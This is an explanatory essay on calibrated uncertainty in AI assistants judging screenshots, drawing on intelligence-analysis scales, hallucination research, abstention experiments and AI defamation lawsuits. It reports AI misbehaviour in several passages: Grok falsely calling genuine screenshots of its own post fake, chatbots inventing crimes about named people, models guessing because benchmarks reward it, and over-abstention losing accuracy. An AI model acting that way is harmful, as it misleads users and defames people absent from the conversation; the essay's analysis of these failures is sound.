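| 5–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely; improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds |
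| 55–80% | Likely; probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely; highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain; nearly certain |

The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate is. An assistant might put two screenshots at 70% after running one search for the first and a dozen well-tested searches for the second. One new finding could easily overturn the first estimate. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

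Analysts also have to explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, what would change their minds. This is useful when no single term fits. For example, if a search of a live account doesn't find the post shown in a screenshot, fabrication could be anything from "unlikely" to "likely", depending on how often genuine posts disappear. An assistant can tell the user what the answer depends on, which picking one of those terms would hide.

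Analysts should still reach a conclusion. Under the directive, they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

### How readers misread the words

A fixed scale works only if readers share it. In an old internal survey, 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers were asked what various expressions of uncertainty meant. They broadly agreed about "likely" and "probable", but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe". Chatbots use "possible" and "might" constantly. "It's possible that she deleted the post" could mean 5% to one reader and 50% to another.

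Even people who know the official scale use their own. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief complains that the directive's scale is restrictive and says analysts are "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to use it. His 30% cutoff doesn't match the directive, which sets the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" at 20%.

Confidence levels have worked worse than probability words. A 2019 critique from the US National Intelligence University, released by ODNI in 2024, points out that Directive 203 never defined "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, so agencies applied different criteria. Senior officials were confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared together, and most products seemed to default to "moderate".

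The critique also questions whether likelihood and confidence can be separated, since the same factors affect both. One of its invented examples is a low-confidence forecast that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow. This is nonsense, because nobody with a poor basis for a forecast should be almost certain of it.

An assistant can avoid most of these problems by pairing a probability word with a rough figure and describing the evidence instead of grading it. "Probably fabricated, perhaps 70%, but I could only check her live account" is clearer than "probably fabricated (moderate confidence)". The figure can look more precise than it is, so it helps to add "perhaps" or "roughly" and to use a round number rather than one like 71%.

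### Why models guess

Language models often start out calibrated. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why that tends to make its probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 answering multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and less so afterward.

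Kalai and colleagues blame much of models' tendency to guess when unsure on how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn the point, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining, however unsure the model is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday. If it guesses a date, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that says it doesn't know.

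"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score:

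p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%.

An assistant that is 70% sure a screenshot is fabricated expects to gain 0.4 points by answering "fake" at the 50% threshold, but to lose 0.2 at 75% and 2 at 90%. It should therefore answer at 50% and abstain at the other two thresholds. In a talk on the paper, co-author Vempala calls this "behavioral calibration".

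Users rarely say how confident an assistant should be before it answers, so the assistant has to set a threshold itself, based on how much a wrong answer would harm the person named. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect real harm, but think it impractical to work out for every question. Unlike a test-taker, an assistant can also say "70% likely to be fake" and explain why, which tells the user more than either "fake" or "I don't know".

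The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another possible cause. If training rewards long, confident answers, the model learns to produce them whether or not they are accurate.

Data for training fact-checking systems can also favour a verdict of "false". *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes a system that checks claims combining text and images. The system rates four verdicts, including "not enough evidence", from 1 to 5, then chooses the most likely. The design is sensible, but 95% of the claims in the training data had been refuted. A system could look accurate on such data by nearly always answering "refuted", and it would learn little about when to withhold judgement.

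### Whether models abstain when an image isn't enough

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested abstention with images. It used 2,079 questions about science diagrams and long documents, about half of which had been made unanswerable, for example by masking part of a picture, removing a page or adding a caption that contradicted the evidence. Three models received the questions, first with ordinary instructions that allowed abstention and then with a warning about the consequences of wrong answers.

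The table shows how often each model correctly abstained on the unanswerable questions.

| Model | Diagrams, ordinary | Diagrams, warned | Documents, ordinary | Documents, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

With the warning, accuracy on the answerable questions fell by at most 6.5 percentage points, and Qwen's accuracy on documents rose slightly. Asking the models for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and counting any answer scored 3 or lower as an abstention, also helped. Without any warning, this raised GPT-5's abstention rate on unanswerable document questions from 2.0% to 58.6%. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models had some information about their own uncertainty but did not use it by default.

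How often Claude abstained depended heavily on the kind of gap. When warned and told to reason step by step, it abstained on 86.4% of questions whose evidence had been removed from a document for the test, but on only 37.6% of those with contradictory captions. For diagrams, it abstained on 78.5% of questions that no picture could have answered, but on only 26.2% of those where masking or cropping had hidden the relevant part.

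A screenshot of a post usually looks complete, and nothing in the picture draws attention to the missing link. If models abstain mostly when a gap is obvious, they may well treat a forgery that looks complete as sufficient evidence.

Abstaining too often is also a failure. When a second AI agent checked the first one's answers, Claude abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable diagram questions under ordinary instructions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. No setup exceeded 65% on both measures.

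All three models are now old, and each question was either answerable or not, whereas evidence about a screenshot can be stronger or weaker. The warning's effect is still relevant because a developer can add such a warning to an assistant's instructions without retraining the model.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the current version, dated 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values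 favour giving the user the evidence along with the verdict.

A rule about expressing uncertainty may give way when it conflicts with something else. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he writes that guidelines are still weak defaults, which context can override without an explicit request. A user who demands a yes or a no might therefore get one. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Those examples may not help a model judge a screenshot with no link or archived copy, which is a difficult case.

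KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the Spec's full range of goals, so they don't show how well any model expresses uncertainty.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more explicit about calibration, which it treats as part of honesty. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. Both approaches should lead to much the same answer about a doubtful screenshot.

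### Three replies to one screenshot

A hedge is useful if the user learns something from it about the particular screenshot. It should cover what the assistant checked, what it found, which conclusion the findings support and how strongly, and what would settle the question. If the same words would fit any other screenshot, the hedge is too general to be useful.

Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of a post by Elin Marrow, a fictional member of a national parliament, dated 14 March: "Nobody up there votes anyway. Let the line close." It shows 3,100 likes. The user says Marrow deleted it within an hour and asks whether the post is real.

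The assistant searches her public account and finds posts from 13 and 15 March but not this one. It finds no news report or reply quoting the words. The earliest copy of the image it can find is from an anonymous account on 20 March. The Wayback Machine has no copy of the post, but it also lacks nine of the ten other posts from her account that the assistant looked up as a test.

Suppose the initial chance of fabrication is 20%. Suppose also that a quarter of genuine screenshotted posts have disappeared, and that reporters or other users would have quoted 60% of those if they came from a politician like Marrow. Then only 10% of genuine posts would be missing and unquoted (0.25 × 0.4), compared with nearly all invented posts. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which raises the odds of a fake from 1:4 to 10:4, or a chance of about 71%.

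Both assumptions are guesses. If half of such posts disappear and people quote only 30% of those, the chance is 42%. If 11.5% disappear and people quote 80% of those, the chance rises to 92%. So 70% is a reasonable middle figure, but an uncertain one.

An overconfident assistant might reply:

> This is fake. There is no record of Marrow posting it, and the spacing of the text is typical of doctored screenshots. She has never said anything like this.

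"This is fake" presents a 70% chance as a certainty, and an assistant that did this routinely would be wrong about three times in ten. "There is no record" implies an exhaustive search, but the archive holds very few of her posts. Odd spacing often has an innocent explanation. The last sentence is the worst, because the assistant can't know everything Marrow has said, and its training data may end before March. An assistant that answered "real, but deleted" would make the same mistake in the other direction, as Grok did with the Musk screenshot.

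An evasive assistant might reply:

> I can't verify social media posts. This screenshot could be edited, or it could show a real post that has since been deleted. I recommend checking reliable sources.

This reply looks modest, but it doesn't give the user what they asked for. The first sentence is misleading because the assistant ran several useful checks and reports none of them. The second is true of every screenshot. If the user takes it to mean fifty-fifty, the expected Brier penalty is 0.25, worse than the 0.21 for saying 70%. The advice about reliable sources doesn't name any, and the assistant has already searched the obvious ones.

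A calibrated assistant might reply:

> There is a roughly 70% chance that this post is fabricated, but I can't confirm it either way. Marrow's account has posts from 13 and 15 March but not this one, though she could have deleted it. I found no news report or reply quoting it, and the earliest copy I found is from an anonymous account on 20 March. The Wayback Machine has no copy, but it holds so few of her posts that this is only weak evidence. My estimate depends on a guess about how often posts like this disappear unnoticed. An archived copy, or a reply to her from 14 March quoting these words, would change my answer.

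| Clause | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "probably fabricated, at roughly 70%" | Gives the judgement first, with a figure so that the user needn't guess what "probably" means |
| "I can't confirm it either way" | Makes clear that 70% is an estimate and not a finding |
| "posts from 13 and 15 March but not this one" | Shows that the search worked on the days around the supposed post |
| "though she could have deleted it" | States the rival explanation without adopting it |
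| "no news report or reply quoting it" | Reports evidence that Marrow couldn't have deleted herself |
| "the earliest copy I found" | Avoids claiming that it is the first copy anywhere |
| "this means little" | Stops the user from counting a nearly worthless result |
| "depends on a guess" | Describes the basis for the estimate separately from the likelihood |
| "would change my answer" | Tells the user what to look for |

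This reply is much longer than the others, and some users will read only the first sentence, but that sentence would still give them roughly the right impression.

### Objections to hedging

The obvious complaint is that hedging is useless. A user who has to decide whether to forward a screenshot can't forward 70% of it.

But people often make yes-or-no decisions from probabilities. A forecaster gives the chance of rain, and people decide whether that is high enough to take an umbrella, given how much they mind getting wet. A user who is just curious about Marrow's post may be satisfied with a 70% chance that it is fake, while a local reporter would need far more certainty before printing that. If the assistant says only "fake", the reporter may print that the post is a forgery without knowing that the assistant was only 70% sure.

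The complaint is fair when the hedge is empty, badly placed or unnecessary. In NPR's test, for example, Meta AI buried its doubts. Directive 203 requires analysts to put their main message up front, and an assistant should do the same. If the post is still live on Marrow's verified account, the assistant should just say that she posted it. Users also learn to ignore hedges from an assistant that hedges about everything.

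A more troubling objection is that people hear "unverified" as "false". If so, an assistant that uses the word to avoid giving a verdict still tells users that the post is fake, which is wrong whenever the post is genuine. This is plausible because readers in the survey of intelligence officials disagreed widely about milder words, though the survey didn't test "unverified". Some users may instead assume that the post is real and the assistant is covering for the politician.

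"Unverified" is a poor answer by itself, even if readers understand it correctly, because it covers such different cases. It can describe any post with no archived copy, but a missing copy means almost nothing for an ordinary account and is strong evidence of a fake for a closely watched one. A user who took "unverified" to mean "false" would usually be wrong about the ordinary account's post and right about the other.

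An assistant can largely avoid being misread by never using the word "unverified" alone. "I couldn't verify this, but that's normal for a small account, and it's probably genuine" is hard to misread, as is "I couldn't verify this, and a real post from a president would almost certainly have left traces." When the evidence is balanced, the assistant should say so: "I couldn't verify this, and what I found doesn't point either way."

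## Harm to the people a screenshot names

An assistant's verdict on a screenshot affects people other than the user. If the assistant calls the screenshot real, it is saying that a particular person wrote those words, which is an accusation if the words are cruel, dishonest or criminal. Calling it fake can also be an accusation, because somebody must have made the fake, and the obvious suspect is whoever shared it.

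### The forged tweet about "actual poison"

In January 2023 Natalia Solenkova, an intensive care doctor in Florida, woke up to find people sharing an image of a tweet she had never written. In it, she appeared to say she would never regret getting the Covid vaccine even if she had "injected actual poison". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Joe Rogan apologizes for discussing doctored tweet on Spotify podcast* (2023), Joe Rogan spent about 11 minutes of his show treating the tweet as genuine. Solenkova told the newspaper that knowingly killing patients was the worst thing a doctor could be accused of.

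Strangers called for Solenkova to lose her certification and told her to go back to Russia, though she is an American citizen. She spent hours asking Twitter to remove the image. Twitter never replied, according to I.M. Matters' *Staying safe on social media* (2023), and Rogan's podcast set off a second round of attacks. Rogan cut the passage and apologised to everyone, "especially the person who got hoaxed". Solenkova objected that he hadn't apologised for defaming her, and said the video was still online.

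The debunking didn't stop the forgery either. In April 2023, Swann checked a similar image on Instagram that made Solenkova seem not to regret giving patients the vaccine even if it killed them (*Those tweets are fake*, 2023). In February 2024, a volunteer was still flagging a forged image of her tweet in a community note (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note*, 2024).

Solenkova supported vaccination and spoke publicly about disinformation, so the post would have seemed roughly consistent with her views to anyone who knew of her. But the text in the original image was longer than Twitter then allowed in a tweet, which an assistant could have caught by counting the characters.

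### A man with a terrorist's name

Chatbots also produce accusations that no user has suggested. In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Microsoft's Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Bing showed users a statement that the technologist had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and gone to prison for 18 years. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration, as Microsoft had asked, and paused the lawsuit.

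The conviction was real but belonged to someone else. An assistant can make the same mistake with a screenshot if it searches for the name and finds offensive posts by another person with that name. It should check that the handle matches, though the account may still be an impostor's, as in the Utah Jazz fan's case.

### When "fake" is the accusation

In July 2025, Grok falsely claimed that screenshots of its own deleted post were fake, which made the people who had shared them look like forgers.

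Politicians sometimes knowingly accuse others of faking genuine recordings. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes how Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes". He said his opponents were releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts had confirmed that the recordings were genuine. An assistant that believed Fouts would have helped him smear whoever released them.

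An assistant should also treat whether an image is fabricated and whether the sender fabricated it as separate questions. Rogan shared the Solenkova forgery because it had fooled him. If an assistant is 90% sure that an image is fake and thinks half the people who share such fakes know they are fake, it should put the chance that this sharer is lying at 45%, and the chance that the sharer made the image lower still.

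### How sure an assistant should be

Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, a the cost of making a false one, and b the cost of withholding a true one. Making the accusation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × b. Making it is the cheaper choice only if:

p > a/(a + b)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed true one, the threshold for making an accusation is a 90% chance that it is true. Of ten accusations that are each 90% likely to be true, about one will be false. Making all ten therefore does about as much harm as making none, which would withhold about nine true accusations.

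The table combines the threshold with the Old Dominion base rate, under which 80% of shared screenshots are genuine. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio the other evidence must reach before an assistant can assert either verdict.

| Cost of a false accusation relative to a missed one | Threshold | Evidence needed for "real" | Evidence needed for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | 4 |
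| 3 times | 75% | None | 12 |
| 9 times | 90% | 2.25 | 36 |
| 19 times | 95% | 4.75 | 76 |
| 99 times | 99% | 25 | 396 |

The "real" column is worryingly lenient. At a threshold of 90%, an assistant could tell a user that the named person wrote the post when the evidence is only 2.25 times as likely if the post is genuine as if it is fake. Most of the assistant's confidence would come from how often other people's screenshots are genuine. That base rate is also uncertain. If 32% of such screenshots are fake, which is the top of the Old Dominion range, the required ratio rises from 2.25 to 4.2.

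A ratio of nine is also too low for an accusation like the one against Solenkova. If the right ratio is 99, an archived copy from the doctor's own account would be enough, but a convincing picture would not.

The 70% estimate for the fictional Elin Marrow post leaves both possibilities below 90%, so the assistant should give the estimate without asserting that she wrote the post or that somebody forged it.

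### Who pays for a mistake

We can roughly compare a and b even though they have no common unit and nobody can say how many uninformed voters equal one harassed doctor. The law often makes such comparisons. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91%. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

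An assistant rarely needs an exact ratio. If reasonable people put it somewhere between 4 and 19, the threshold lies between 80% and 95%. An estimate of 70% is below any threshold in that range and one of 99% is above it, so the exact ratio matters only for estimates between 80% and 95%.

An assistant that wrongly treats a screenshot as real can harm the alleged author, who isn't in the conversation and may never learn that it took place. The user, however, wants an answer and notices when the assistant withholds one. If a developer judges its assistant by how satisfied users are, it will count the user's frustration and mostly miss the harm to the alleged author. The assistant has to consider the alleged author's interests deliberately, because nobody else in the conversation is likely to raise them.

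If 1,000 users ask about the same screenshot and the assistant gives them all the same wrong answer, it does more harm than if only one had asked. This is true whether the assistant repeats a false accusation or withholds a true one. If both harms grow a thousandfold, the threshold for repeating an accusation does not change.

When many users ask one assistant about the same screenshot, they may all get the same wrong answer. For a given error rate, these shared mistakes raise the expected harm to the person named only if harm grows faster than the number of people who believe the accusation, which seems likely. One person who wrongly believes that a doctor poisons patients may do nothing, but thousands can start a harassment campaign. Users can also post the assistant's answers as confirmation of one another, although all the answers come from one system. If a thousand people checked the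 screenshot separately, they would make different mistakes, and some would contradict the rest.

Suppose withholding a true accusation does 1 unit of harm per user and making a false one does 9. For 1,000 users, the totals are 1,000 and 9,000. If a false accusation on that scale also sets off harassment that does another 10,000 units of harm, the ratio rises from 9 to 19, and the confidence needed to make the accusation rises from 90% to 95%.

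### What plaintiffs have to prove

Several people and companies have sued over false accusations by AI systems. None of the main cases involves a screenshot, and in most of them the system produced the accusation, whereas an assistant that wrongly calls a forged post real is endorsing an accusation the user already has. The cases still give some idea of when a company is legally responsible for what its system tells people.

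A central question has been whether anyone believed the statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew ChatGPT could fabricate information, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

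Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much better claim to actual harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers told the firm they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general. The government had never sued it. Wolf River wants more than $100 million. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

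Plaintiffs also try to prove that the company knew about the problem. In the United States, a public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI falsely told users he had a criminal record and faced accusations of sexual assault. He says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the answers he is suing over date from 14 August on.

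Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but this figure needs particular caution because it came from Google's AI. Google argued that he couldn't accuse the system of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams let the figure stand for now because it might be true.

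Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, makes a similar argument about notice. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that the false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he complained.

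Data protection law offers another route. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, the answer contained a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons, along with accurate details including his home town and the number of his children. The complaint relies on the European rule that personal data must be accurate, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone else believed the answer.

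| Case | False accusation | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Terrorism conviction | On hold for arbitration |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Lawsuit by the state | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck's suit against Meta | Role in the Capitol attack | Settled, August 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Sexual assault and other crimes | Going ahead after a ruling in July 2026 |
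| *Keene v. Google* | Murder | Partly going ahead; amended complaint filed in October 2026 |
| Holmen's complaint | Murder of his children | Filed in March 2025; outcome unclear |

### Whether a disclaimer helps

AI companies argue that they warn users not to trust every answer. In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Illinois that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users wouldn't believe that AI Overviews convey facts (*Google*, Mealey's, 2026).

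The Georgia court gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight. The ABA Journal reports that Judge Cason held that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and that she noted OpenAI's "extensive steps" to warn users. Walters had argued that this would let companies avoid liability too easily. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his comparison of OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …"

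Adams declined to follow the Georgia decision at such an early stage and left the question for later. The Georgia court had evidence of which warnings Riehl saw, but Adams had no evidence of what Google's disclaimer said, how prominent it was or whether people who asked about Starbuck saw it.

A Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to fraud, partly by inventing connections to other firms. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes a search that combined one company's name with the German word for a fraud scheme. In its defence, Google pointed to its AI label and its links to sources. The judges rejected this outright, saying that the overview was a complete answer in itself and that casual readers had no reason to check the links. Eight days after the companies complained to Google, a search still produced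 much the same claims.

The Munich court issued a preliminary injunction in a judgment dated 28 May 2026. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google will appeal. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview in that case wasn't false when read in full.

The Georgia and Munich rulings come from different legal systems, and the facts of the cases also differ. Riehl was an experienced user, and OpenAI's expert testified that the answer contained warnings and contradictions. The Munich judges found nothing in the overview to make a reader doubt it. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes", like a hedge that would fit any screenshot, gives readers no specific reason to doubt a particular answer.

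Walters's comparison with gossip is still somewhat persuasive. If an assistant volunteers that there is a 30% chance a named doctor wrote something monstrous, it spreads the accusation despite the hedge. Giving the same estimate to a user who asks about the screenshot does less harm, because he has already seen the accusation.

### The liar's dividend

Caution about unverifiable screenshots can also help the guilty. As people learn how easy forgery has become, a politician caught doing something wrong can more plausibly call the evidence fake. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

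Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether the tactic works. Each participant read a transcript or watched a video about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive remark. Some participants then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false and misleading or, for videos, a deepfake.

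The response came in two versions, one stressing that nobody can know what to believe any more ("informational uncertainty") and one blaming the politician's opponents ("oppositional rallying"). In four of the five experiments, a comparison group saw no response at all. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each version raised support, in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues cite a convention that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

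| Evidence and response | February 2021 | November 2022 | All experiments with a no-response group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Text, blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Video, uncertainty | No significant effect | No significant effect | – |
| Video, blaming opponents | No significant effect | 0.14 | – |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read the text and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either false claim. The claims reduced opposition among supporters of both the politician's party and the opposing party.

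It is less clear whether they worked by changing what people believed. Earlier experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the last one, participants were asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and agreement fell from 44% to about 36%.

Another experiment compared the uncertainty response, in which the politician claims fakery, with an apology and with a plain denial. The uncertainty response earned the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. It also earned more support than a plain denial, but that difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the dividend may come as much from ordinary lying as from public anxiety about forgery.

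Real politicians may gain less than these figures suggest, because participants saw the scandal and the response almost together, whereas voters may see them days apart. They may also gain more, because the researchers left out politicians currently in office, who have keener supporters. None of the experiments used screenshots, so this is a guess, but denials probably work about as well against screenshots of posts as against text, because such screenshots are mostly text and easy to fake.

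An assistant can unintentionally help people dismiss real evidence as fake. When images of police violence in Catalonia appeared in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos and urged patience. An assistant that answers every embarrassing screenshot with "this could have been edited" creates the same vague doubt, and a politician who did write the post in the screenshot can quote that answer to deny it.

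Specific evidence is a better answer to a false denial. In one of the experiments, some participants saw a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim of misinformation, and among them the claim no longer increased support for the politician. The increase was small (0.08), so this is only modest evidence, but it fits common sense. If an assistant has an archived copy of a post that its author denies, it should mention the copy in its first sentence.

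Correction systems are much better at exposing fakes than at confirming genuine posts. Wack and Warren found that contributors had written 2,981 community notes confirming posts that users had questioned. X's rules let it show only notes that call a post misleading, so readers never saw those confirmations beneath the posts. Someone wrongly accused of forging a screenshot therefore can't count on a note to clear them, which makes an assistant's confirmation more valuable.

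The liar's dividend therefore makes it more harmful to wrongly call a genuine post fake, and an assistant should demand strong evidence before doing so. It also increases b, the harm of staying silent when the post is genuine. If b triples, the ratio of the harm from a false accusation to b falls from nine to three, and the threshold for saying "she wrote it" drops from 90% to 75%. But at 75%, up to a quarter of the accusations could be false, and it would not help a forger's victim to know that the policy catches liars. The assistant should keep the higher threshold for stating flatly that she wrote the post, and tell the user about weaker evidence.

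### Public figures, private people and victims of abuse

The potential harms differ most between public and private people. Voters have an interest in what a politician posted, so withholding a true answer does more harm than it would for a private person. A politician can also answer a false accusation in front of a large audience. Because many people watch a politician's account, a search is more likely to show whether the post was real.

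The public loses little by not knowing whether a private person, such as a dentist, was rude to a neighbour, but the dentist could lose patients over a forged screenshot. An AI assistant should therefore almost never tell a user that a private person wrote a damaging post without a working link, an archived copy or an admission.

Many people are somewhere in between. Solenkova had chosen to speak publicly about medicine, but she couldn't reach Rogan's audience to correct him. An assistant should consider how well the person could answer a false charge, which it can't always judge from a job title or follower count.

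Victims of abuse are the hardest case for a cautious assistant. Someone who receives threats may have only screenshots because the sender deleted the messages. If the assistant says it can't verify the screenshots, it may sound as if it doesn't believe the victim, and if it says they look edited, it accuses the victim of inventing the abuse. The 20% base rate doesn't apply to private messages, so the assistant has no statistical reason for suspicion.

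An AI assistant can't simply believe every screenshot it is shown, because an abuser can forge messages to turn a partner's family or employer against her. Zaki and colleagues point out that screenshots can make a person a target for collective criticism and harassment. Someone can use forged screenshots in the same way.

The threshold helps here because it depends on what the assistant is about to do. If a user shows it threats from a former partner and asks for help, it can take her account as given and suggest that she keep the phone, save the original conversation, note the dates and contact a support service or the police. If her account is false, that advice does little harm, so a is small and the threshold is low enough that she doesn't have to prove anything.

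Suppose a woman has a screenshot of threatening messages and asks an assistant to help her publish the name of the man who appears to have sent them. Publishing his name could do him serious harm if the messages are forged, so the assistant needs much stronger evidence than the screenshot before it helps. The same applies if the man's employer uploads the screenshot and asks whether he sent the threats. The assistant can tell the employer that a screenshot can't establish who wrote the messages, that this is no reason to think the woman forged them, and that the messages on her phone or the platform's records could settle the question.
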